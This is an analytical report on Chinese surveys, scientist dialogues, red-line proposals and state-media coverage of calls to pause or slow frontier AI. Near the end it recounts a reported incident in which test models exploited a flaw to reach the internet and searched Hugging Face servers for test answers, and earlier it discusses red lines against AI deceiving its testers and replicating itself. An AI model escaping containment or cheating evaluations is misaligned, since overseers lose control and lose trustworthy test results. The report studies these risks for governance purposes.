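Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University between 18 and 20 April 2024 for *Survey*, an article for the American think tank the Jamestown Foundation. They asked whether the students would support pausing the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months. About 35 percent agreed, 43 percent disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

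Support was thus close to the 33 percent in Zeng's survey, while opposition was higher. Students who doubted that a pause would work had no separate answer to choose, so many may have simply disagreed. The question also covered large AI systems in general, whereas the letter exempted those no stronger than GPT-4. The higher opposition therefore does not mean that opinion had hardened.

The students' other answers help explain their reluctance. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm. Only 17 percent worried that it could eventually threaten the human race, while 64 percent did not, although half expected it to become more intelligent than people one day. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI that pursues the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Yet when they ranked only the dangers of AI, existential risk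 got the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Many apparently considered extinction one of the worst things AI might do, but not a likely one.

As in 2023, regulation was far more popular than a pause. About 85 percent of the students agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 61 percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. A worldwide pause would need such cooperation, but most of the students apparently wanted the two countries to cooperate on something other than a pause.

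Corvino and Li recruited the students through members-only online forums at each university and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each through WeChat. This kept out bots and repeat answers, but students had to share their account names, and some may have given the answers they thought the authorities preferred. This risk is greatest for the questions about regulation and relations with the United States. A pause was less obviously political, although students may have guessed that a country trying to catch up in AI would not welcome one. Students at China's two most selective universities are also not typical of the country.

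### Surveys published in 2025 and 2026

Four later surveys included people in China, but none appears to have asked whether AI development should pause, slow down or stop short of superintelligence. All four teams finished collecting answers before the slowdown calls of September 2026, so what people in China think of those calls is unknown.

*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has the closest thing to a question about loss of control. The center collected 2,000 valid answers online in July and September 2025, with quotas for sex, age, region and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated how much each of 17 dangers threatened China. One was "uncontrolled" general and super AI becoming a reality, which about 8 percent rated a very high threat and 21 percent a relatively high one. It ranked 13th, with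 an average score of 2.86 out of 5. Nuclear war scored lower, at 2.66, so respondents did not dismiss uncontrolled AI. But they were more worried about foreign countries cutting China off from technology, which scored 3.28. People with these priorities may well see a foreign call to slow down as another attempt to hold China back.

AI researchers seem to worry even less about extinction, at least when they have to name a single worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, conducted in June and July 2024. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control, which means keeping AI in line with human values and under human control. About 300 respondents worked in China, but the paper does not compare these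 worries by country, and the survey was only in English. The 3 percent figure also does not measure support for a pause, because a person who worries most about misinformation may still fear extinction and want a pause.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a KPMG survey led by a University of Melbourne team, found that only 10 percent of respondents in China thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. Although 67 percent were concerned about negative outcomes and 63 percent believed that AI needed regulation, 69 percent considered the existing safeguards sufficient. Most people who want AI regulated may therefore be content with China's existing rules.

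*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China, conducted in December 2025, two months after the superintelligence statement. Agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, at 5.59 on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents also chose repeatedly between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. The proposals' features varied at random so that the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered.

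Across all seven countries, a proposal was about 12 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. In China the preference for safety was among the weakest and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.072), but was significant without the survey weights. Chinese respondents also preferred government rules to rules made by technology firms, and national regulation to international regulation. None of the proposals involved a pause, but a worldwide pause would fit poorly with the preference for national regulation.

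## Scientist dialogues and the red lines they proposed

More than twice as many people at mainland Chinese institutions have signed joint statements with Western scientists about the dangers of frontier AI as are known to have signed calls to pause or prohibit it. At least 25 of them signed one or more statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), five meetings held between 2023 and 2026. These signatories included heads of Chinese AI companies, none of whom is known to have signed a call for a pause or prohibition. In the IDAIS statements, the signatories asked for red lines, tests, and proof of safety from developers. None of the statements calls for a general halt, but the first three propose rules that could stop an individual developer from building a more powerful model.

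### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Their partners were the Ditchley Foundation, the American nonprofit FAR AI, and Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). They released their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit.

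CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories. Four worked in mainland China: Yao and Zhang at Tsinghua, Zeng Yi at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The signatories agreed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.

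The signatories also recommended red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies, if the system crossed one. They did not yet specify the lines, but developers of the most advanced models would have to show regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross them. The Chinese version is slightly stricter than the English. In English, developers "should" demonstrate this "to regulators' satisfaction", while in Chinese they must (必须) prove it to obtain the regulators' approval.

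The conveners stressed different things in the press release. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training a system, and Russell added that if they couldn't, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao called for a global effort to ensure AI's "safe progress". Zhang and Yao had signed the same text as Bengio and Russell, but neither mentioned stopping developers in the release.

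### The Beijing red lines, March 2024

The scientists specified the lines five months later in Beijing, where they met on 10 and 11 March 2024. BAAI hosted the meeting with the Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, which the signatories described as a list that they would extend:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems that are at least as capable.
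- **Power seeking.** A system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting weapon development.** A system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, and it must not breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** A system must not be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
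- **Deception.** A system must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross one of the other lines.

Testing for the other four lines depends on the fifth, because a model that can deceive its testers makes every other test unreliable. Most of the lines also contain a word that needs a definition, such as "unduly", "substantially" or "serious". A rule against substantial help with weapons is of little use until experts agree on how much help a textbook or a search engine already gives.

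The signatories proposed that governments immediately register models and training runs above certain thresholds, which would give them ways to stop dangerous models from being distributed or operated. A country's developers would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its regulations met a common standard. Scientists would develop tests before there was a meaningful risk of a model crossing a red line. Developers would then have to use rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their models would not cross one.

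On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. According to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The release does not name them, and expressing enthusiasm at a private meeting did not commit them to anything. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, told Silicon UK he had found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines.

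### Venice and Shanghai

The third meeting, in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, dealt with how to enforce the lines. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the four founders again convened it. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories made three proposals:

- National safety authorities should agree on how to prepare for emergencies, with registration of models, reports of incidents and tripwires that would trigger a response.
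- Developers should submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe, before releasing any model above set thresholds.
- Governments and philanthropists should pay for independent research on verification, so that states could check the claims of developers and perhaps of one another.

One provision of the second proposal comes close to a pause. For models above a threshold, states "could require that independent experts approve" the safety case before any further training, and a developer whose case failed would have to stop. The signatories also wanted an eventual international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

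The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. The Safe AI Forum held it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Earlier signatories had mostly described future systems, but those in Shanghai wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, whose head signed the statement, interpreted this in its *Special Edition* newsletter as a heightened sense of urgency.

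The demands changed little. They still called for developers to assure the safety of frontier models, for countries to commit to verifiable global red lines, and for governments and companies to invest in systems that are safe by design. According to *WAIC 2025*, an article that a trade publication posted on the Chinese portal NetEase, developers were also asked to make it possible to switch a model off at any time. The Ditchley Park statement had also included shutdown, but as a penalty for crossing a red line.

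### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting focused more on people misusing AI than on AI escaping control. The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted Yao, Zhang, Bengio, Russell and others at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR published the meeting's statement in both languages. The signatories predicted that within a year, criminals, terrorists and even individuals with few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They expected biological misuse to follow.

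They mainly recommended that states, particularly the United States and China, recognise this common threat and work together to prevent it. Most of the measures are defensive. The cybersecurity measures include protecting hospitals, water supplies and electricity grids, and giving trusted defenders early access to new models so that they can fix weaknesses first. The biosecurity measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA and removing dangerous knowledge from training data.

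Under one proposed measure, governments and developers would set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger tests and "delayed release", backed by a legal agreement and not just voluntary promises. The signatories noted that such delays need not be permanent. They considered them especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and a developer cannot recall. Chinese companies publish many of their best models with open weights, so the rule would affect them at least as much as their American rivals. The rule would delay only the release, so the developer could keep the model in-house and train the next one.

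The signatories did not use the term "red line". Near the end, they said the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning of wider risks, including loss of control. They also compared a serious AI disaster to Chernobyl, which had turned the public against nuclear power, and argued that such a disaster would squander AI's benefits. A government eager to develop AI can easily accept this argument for safety.

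Other unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts had also turned to misuse by non-state actors. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which the American nonprofit NTI issued with a Chinese arms control association in February, concerns non-state actors who misuse biology. That same month, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy met the Brookings Institution in Munich to discuss misuse of AI by such groups. Lu Chuanying, Xiao Qian and colleagues then examined what terrorists could do with capable language models, and whether China and the United States could contain the risk, in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖, 2026). Both governments want to keep dangerous tools from terrorists, and neither has to slow its own laboratories to do so. This may partly explain the change of subject,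 although AI's rapid progress at hacking is a sufficient reason by itself.

### The Chinese signatories

The table gives the mainland signatories by institution, based mainly on the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. For London, it includes only Yao and Zhang, the two Chinese signatories named in Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

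| Institution | Signatories and meetings |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (all five); Fu Ying and Xue Lan (Beijing, Venice, Shanghai); He Tianxing (Venice, Shanghai); Xu Wei (Shanghai) |
| BAAI | Zhang Hongjiang (Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice); Wang Zhongyuan (Beijing, Venice); Huang Tiejun (Beijing) |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi (Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice) |
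| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Lu Chaochao (Venice, Shanghai); Yang Chao (Venice); Fu Jie (Shanghai) |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Wei Kai and Hu Naying (Shanghai) |
| Peking University | Yang Yaodong (Beijing, Venice) |
| Fudan University | Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong (Shanghai) |
| Zhipu AI | Zhang Peng (Beijing); Tang Jie (Venice) |
| ByteDance | Li Hang (Beijing) |
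| StepFun | Zhu Yibo (Shanghai) |
| RealAI | Tian Tian (Beijing, Shanghai) |
| AsiaInfo | Edward Tian (Beijing) |
| Concordia AI | Brian Tse (Shanghai) |

Zhang Peng is the chief executive of Zhipu, one of China's leading developers of language models, and Tang Jie was its chief scientist. Li Hang was ByteDance's head of research, and Zhu Yibo cofounded StepFun, which also builds large models. These executives apparently found a red line easier to accept than a halt, since it let their companies keep building models. They may also have found it harder to refuse colleagues at a meeting than to ignore an appeal on an English web page.

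### How a red line would work

A pause needs only a date and a level of computing power or capability to be workable. A red line depends on how a model behaves, so someone has to be able to tell when a model shows the forbidden behaviour or is about to. A working red line needs at least four things:

1. A definition precise enough for two laboratories to reach the same verdict on the same model.
2. A test for the behaviour that the model can't cheat.
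3. An early-warning threshold some way before the line, because a test that detects the behaviour only once it is present comes too late.
4. An authority that can order a developer to stop, and can find out whether it did.

The Venice signatories proposed that models below early-warning thresholds need only limited testing, while those above them would need a safety case and possibly the approval of independent experts. Some Chinese institutions now have frameworks with similar thresholds, including one that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in the week of the Shanghai meeting.

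The signatories in Beijing and Venice put the burden of proof on developers, and those in Venice also admitted that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control very advanced AI. Although the signatories did not say so, these positions together imply that a state demanding a convincing safety case before further training would halt that training until the science existed. Like the pause in the superintelligence statement, this one would end when a condition was met rather than on a set date, but it would apply at a lower level of capability. The Venice signatories wrote only that states "could" demand this, which allowed both people who wanted a halt and people who did not to sign the statement.

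### When AI helps to build its successor

The red line on self-improvement is the hardest to apply, because every frontier company now uses AI in its research. The Beijing signatories would allow self-improvement only with both human approval and human assistance. They counted the creation of more capable systems as self-improvement, so the rule covers a model that builds its successor, even if the model itself does not change.

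| What happens in the laboratory | Does it cross the Beijing line? |
|---|---|
| Researchers design the next model and use AI to write code and run experiments | No. People both approve and assist |
| AI does all of the research, and a manager only authorises the training run | Yes, as worded. There is approval but no assistance |
| AI begins to train a successor without asking anyone | Yes |
| A model could do all of this alone, but safeguards keep it from trying | Disputable. It depends on what "able to" means |

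Read literally, the words "able to" in the statement prohibit an ability, even if the model never uses it. The organisers read the statement this way in their press release, which describes a prohibition on developing systems that *can* autonomously replicate or improve. On this reading, a company might cross the line just by making its model a good enough researcher. On the looser reading, a model without access to the necessary chips and data is not able to improve itself, so the company can keep making it more skilful as long as its security prevents that access.

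A laboratory that uses AI to help build its next model therefore does not cross the line while people do a real share of the work. The Beijing statement gives no number for how large that share must be, and a company under competitive pressure would have a strong reason to count a manager's signature as assistance. An evaluator could measure how often a model completes research projects of increasing length without help, and set the early-warning threshold at, say, half of the projects.

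Dario Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement sped up progress in 2026, which suggests that companies have moved closer to the second case in the table. His proposed speed limit, under which AI could not do all the work of building its successors, resembles the condition the Beijing signatories set more than two years earlier. MIRI quotes TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, as writing in September 2026 that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" that demanded vigilance.

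### Links to the pause appeals

Several leading people took part in both the dialogues and the appeals. Bengio and Russell advised on the pause letter and helped to found IDAIS seven months later. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, signed the Ditchley Park and Shanghai statements. Zeng Yi signed the pause letter before he joined the dialogues. Yao and Zhang had signed four IDAIS statements before they signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025, three months after the Shanghai statement.

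The open letters and the IDAIS statements also word their safety conditions similarly. The pause letter called for systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with outside auditors to check, and the Ditchley Park statement called for proof that satisfied regulators. The Venice statement requires a safety case that convinces the scientific community, and the superintelligence statement requires "broad scientific consensus" on safety. All four make development depend on persuading someone other than the developer. But the Venice statement would have systems judged one at a time, while the superintelligence statement calls for prohibiting a whole class of them. The superintelligence statement also requires strong public support, which the IDAIS statements do not.

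The same circle came closest to endorsing a halt in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control* lists Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi among the paper's authors, along with Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The paper argued that governments must be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable future systems if these show worrying capabilities, until there is adequate protection. It did not call for a halt at the time. Two of the four Chinese scholars signed a call to prohibit superintelligence 17 months later.

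### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, a month before the superintelligence statement, a wider group took the idea of red lines to the United Nations. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level meeting in New York. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and CHAI organised the call. According to their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at launch. More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed.

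The individual signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Xue is not known to have signed any of the pause appeals or the Statement on AI Risk, so red lines seem to be the form of concern he finds acceptable. The organisations listed on the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, include both BAAI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng leads, as well as Z.ai, the name that Zhipu now uses abroad. A company's signature is stronger evidence of its position than its chief executive's signature at a conference.

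PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, also signed. It could sign alongside a company that builds frontier models because the text contains no specific red line. The organisers say on the website that scientists and diplomats would have to define the lines. One of their examples is a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". They attribute this to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but have dropped the Beijing requirement of human assistance. Under their wording, a company could authorise AI to do all of its research without breaking the rule.

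The organisers present red lines as a way to prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue", which is the opposite of a general pause. But they also cite OpenAI's rule for the most dangerous cyber capabilities as a model. Under that rule, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Any red line backed by such a rule is a conditional pause for the developer that reaches it.

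The details are still far from agreed. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists candidate red lines from a meeting of experts, in areas from manipulation to autonomous weapons, but warns that they do not represent full consensus among the participants. The campaign reports six workshops in its first six months, with representatives from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO. It does not mention officials from China or the United States, and an agreement without those two countries would leave out the main developers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, August 2026) described them as moving further apart. With less than a month to the deadline, governments do not appear to have reached the agreement the signatories wanted.

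### Objections and the organisers' replies

None of the IDAIS signatories could commit a government. Ya-Qin Zhang said in the Venice press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He is a founder of the dialogues and gave no example, so his remark is weak evidence of influence. Other signatories' ties to the government are more persuasive. The Carnegie Endowment counts Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan among the leading figures of CnAISDA, the network that advises the government. Wei Kai and Hu Naying work for CAICT, an industry ministry research institute that evaluates AI models and helps write standards. They did not sign on the ministry's behalf, but people so close to it would probably not sign a text it objected to.

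In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began to discuss nuclear weapons in 1957. He advises the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so he has an interest in the flattering comparison. Pugwash shows that unofficial talks can help prepare for treaties, but governments negotiated those treaties years later, after deciding for themselves that they wanted limits.

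Chinese officials might also distrust the dialogues as a foreign project. The Safe AI Forum grew out of an American nonprofit, and three of the five meetings took place in Europe. But two of the four founders work at Tsinghua, Chinese institutions co-hosted two meetings, and mainland signatories made up about half of the list in both Beijing and Shanghai. Chinese researchers have also worked on red lines independently. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, all at institutes in Beijing, wrote a paper on red lines against existential risk that would constrain the people and organisations behind AI as well as the systems. Most of the Chinese researchers behind the idea, however, belong to a small circle that often meets Western colleagues.

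The lack of enforcement is a more serious weakness. Soon after the Beijing meeting, DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) called the lines a "wish list" and suggested that AI had already crossed some of them or soon would. The article suggested that coding tools might be close to improving themselves, and called it naive to believe that China and Western powers were not already using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The signatories had written that keeping the lines was possible but would take a concerted effort. The organisers of the Global Call give more detail on enforcement, proposing a treaty, national regulators who license advanced systems, and an international body to verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

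They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can agree on prohibitions, but the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. An AI agreement would also be hard to verify, because a laboratory can hide the training of a model more easily than a country can hide a nuclear test. The Venice signatories recognised this problem when they asked for research on verification, including mechanisms built into AI chips.

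AI systems have come close to the red line on cyberattacks, and there is no one to enforce it. In 2024 the signatories wrote that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. Two years later in London, Yao, Zhang and their colleagues wrote that some frontier systems could execute offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Such a system may not have crossed the line if a person still chose the target and gave the order. But under the rules proposed at Ditchley Park and Venice, regulators would by then have been asking its developer for proof of safety, and would have shut the system down if it crossed. The London signatories asked for stronger defences and a delay before release, without invoking those rules.

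## How Chinese state media covered the calls

The clearest endorsement of a pause in Chinese state media appeared in the English-language *China Daily* in April 2023. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, has since published warnings that AI could escape human control, but no support for a pause. The closest to such support in an authoritative outlet is a January 2026 *People's Daily* interview in which Zeng Yi said it was better to slow down a bit. In July 2026, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website accepted that the danger was real but rejected any refusal to develop AI.

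### China Daily's "suspension button"

On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter came out, China Daily ran an unsigned comment in its Opinion Line column. *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) said, "It is time that a suspension button is pressed for giant AI systems," and described this as the only way to keep high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. It also mentioned potential risks to human survival, more than three years before that idea caused a stir in *Qiushi*.

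The writer argued briefly that technology had become so much a part of life that developers must build human values into it. More than 2,000 people had signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 guidelines drawn up in 2017, and over 100 similar documents had followed. The writer apparently thought these were not enough, but did not explain what a six-month pause in training would add.

The comment mentions China only in its photo caption, which reports that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause or a slowdown. The writer called for someone to impose a pause, without naming a government or company. A pause at GPT-4's level would have stopped American labs first, so China had little to lose from the endorsement.

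It is unclear how far the comment represents the newspaper's own position. It has no byline, and it lacks the disclaimer China Daily attaches to many interviews, that the views are not necessarily its own, which suggests the paper stood behind it. But a short comment on a foreign news story is not a considered editorial line. The comment shows that editors at a state newspaper saw no harm in supporting a pause in 2023, but because most of the paper's readers are foreigners, it is not evidence that anyone was making the case to a Chinese audience.

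### Zeng Yi in *People's Daily*

It is unclear how Chinese outlets reported the superintelligence statement when it came out in October 2025. On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily* printed *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence* (为何全球关注超级人工智能), an exchange between the paper's commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi. Peng first recalled how fast AI had advanced in 2025 and how enthusiastically people talked about artificial general intelligence, then turned to superintelligence.

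Zeng's answer depends on the difference between artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. In the English excerpts that China Daily published in February, he described artificial general intelligence as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad prospects for use. He said superintelligence would surpass people in every respect, and he expected it to be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people often could not follow. It might be "superaltruistic" or "super-malevolent", and nobody could know in advance. Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could end in catastrophe, he said, because its abilities would magnify the error.

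He then explained why current safety methods would not be enough. Developers can handle privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking a model, repairing it and testing it again. To give a model human values, they mostly rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Zeng thought this would probably fail with a superintelligence. He hoped instead that such a system could develop empathy and moral intuition by itself, but did not say how to bring that about.

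Zeng did not ask for a prohibition in the English excerpts. The word appears only in the editor's note, in quotation marks, where the editors described the superintelligence statement as an open letter that called for a "temporary" prohibition and had won support from some AI pioneers. "Temporary" makes the statement sound milder than it is, since the conditions for lifting the prohibition may never be met. The editors also did not mention that two of China's best-known computer scientists had signed. They left out Peng's questions, so readers cannot tell from the English version whether he and Zeng discussed a prohibition in the Chinese original.

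One of Zeng's demands, however, comes fairly close to the superintelligence statement. He said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent the "reckless development of superintelligence in the absence of rules". Read strictly, this would rule out building superintelligence until there are rules. That condition is much easier to meet than the statement's requirement of scientific consensus and strong public support, which might never come, because a government could write rules in a year. Zeng's demand would also leave Chinese companies free to pursue artificial general intelligence, which he treated as a useful tool.

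The exchange is the best evidence that an authoritative outlet has aired something like the call. *People's Daily* published an interview by one of its own commentators with a man who had signed the pause letter. But an interview commits the paper to much less than an editorial would, and the request was only to slow down "a bit", not to stop.

Foreign readers got the message in a stronger form than Chinese readers did. The *People's Daily* headline was about why the world was interested in superintelligence. China Daily ran the excerpts under "From the Press" with the headline "Better slow than sorry". Within a month it ran two more interviews from the Chinese press: *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), with Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), with a former vice-minister of science. Both headlines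 were about control, which is compatible with any speed of development.

### The Party's journals in the summer of 2026

In June, *Qiushi*'s sister magazine *Hongqi Wengao* published nearly the opposite view of AI from Zeng's. In the first of three essays that the editors had commissioned on what people need as AI grows stronger, Yang Jianlei (杨建磊, 2026) called AI a new tool of production, without consciousness, judgement or moral responsibility. Zeng had said that superintelligence could not be compared to any tool in history. Yang considered both the panic about machines replacing people and the blind faith that algorithms can solve everything to be misconceptions, and warned that these could lead to strategic misjudgement.

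Yang was more worried about China falling behind. He listed advantages such as plentiful electricity and a complete industrial base, but said that China still depended on others for the best training chips and that its researchers were used to improving on foreign breakthroughs rather than making their own. From this perspective, a pause would waste an opportunity.

*Qiushi*'s website published a commentary on 19 July, two days after Xi Jinping said that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. Expanding on that phrase, the website's commentator (求是网评论员, 2026) wrote that "stability without speed is stagnation" and that speed without stability is reckless. The byline is institutional, so the article represents the website rather than an outside contributor. The risks it lists are biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data, none of which involves AI escaping control.

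Five days later the same website published a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) on who should take the blame for AI that may get out of control (谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？). It followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it begins, "What people have long worried about has finally happened."

Zhong explained that OpenAI was testing how well the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could find and exploit security flaws. Its researchers had loosened the models' safety restrictions to measure their full ability but kept the models off the open internet. The models exploited a flaw to get online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and searched its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who breaks out of the examination hall to look for the answers in the teacher's drawers.

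Zhong's lesson is more sophisticated than this comparison. Zhong argued that a model can do harm without malice if it has a goal, enough tools and persistence. Even if developers could guarantee that everything they told it was safe, it might combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a course of action they never imagined. This is a standard argument in Western AI safety research, and Zhong illustrated it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that covers the Earth in paperclips.

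Zhong discussed whether loss of control is a real risk, citing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk. The commentary also included Yann LeCun's objection that people project their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that, despite such doubts, more and more people regarded the risk as real rather than science fiction.

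But Zhong wrote that the response to the risk must "by no means" be to refuse to develop or use AI. Zhong argued that governance should speed up while development continues, and that leading companies should proceed prudently, put guardrails on their models, deploy frontier models safely, define what an AI agent may decide and keep a record of what it does. Zhong also faulted American policy for leaving too much to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and presented the break-in as proof. Zhong described European regulation as too strict for innovation, leaving China as the sensible middle.

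Zhong rejected a position more extreme than any of the appeals. Neither the pause letter nor the superintelligence statement calls for giving up AI. The commentary therefore does not argue against a pause itself, though its tone leaves little doubt that the author would oppose one. Dario Amodei drew the opposite lesson from the same incident.

### *Global Times* in September

*Global Times* reported the American warnings before it attacked the American proposal. On 10 September it ran a news item on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig translated the opening, which is neutral, into English in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). The reporter relayed an article by the American outlet Axios, including its caveat that the researchers did not see an imminent high-level threat, and did not mock them or suspect a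 plot. Guangming Online, another state outlet, republished the item.

Two days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the newspaper's coverage turned hostile, portraying his plan as a cold-war script aimed at China. The description has some basis, since Amodei put agreement among democracies first and wanted tighter export controls. A Chinese editor could reasonably conclude that China would fall behind. But the criticism concerns Amodei's motives and the plan's effect on China, and has no bearing on whether he was right that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

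The neutral report covered a warning from researchers, while the hostile articles covered an American chief executive's proposal that included terms for China. The Party tabloid's hostility is therefore better evidence that it opposed the plan than that it doubted the danger. The hostility is also hard to reconcile with Zhong's July commentary on a Party website, which accused the United States of caring too little about safety. When the executive asked for more caution in September, the tabloid accused him of scheming. The two outlets had different writers, but both blamed the United States.

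Articles for foreign readers gave different impressions of how alarmed Beijing was. On 14 September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that the warnings had drawn attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. The next day, in the same paper's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use the technology to tear society apart.

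### *Qiushi*'s warning about an "intelligence explosion"

The strongest warning came on 16 November, in *Qiushi*'s 22nd issue of the year. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that major risks "that threaten human survival" might even appear.

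The warning is a single sentence in a long article, at the end of a paragraph about dangers that cross borders. Earlier in that paragraph, Qing discussed deepfakes that had stirred up public opinion in several countries, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing put disorder caused by people first, as Thorbecke's column would suggest, but introduced the danger from AI itself as "more alarming". Qing did not specify which models had shown signs of escaping control, though those involved in the Hugging Face break-in are obvious candidates.

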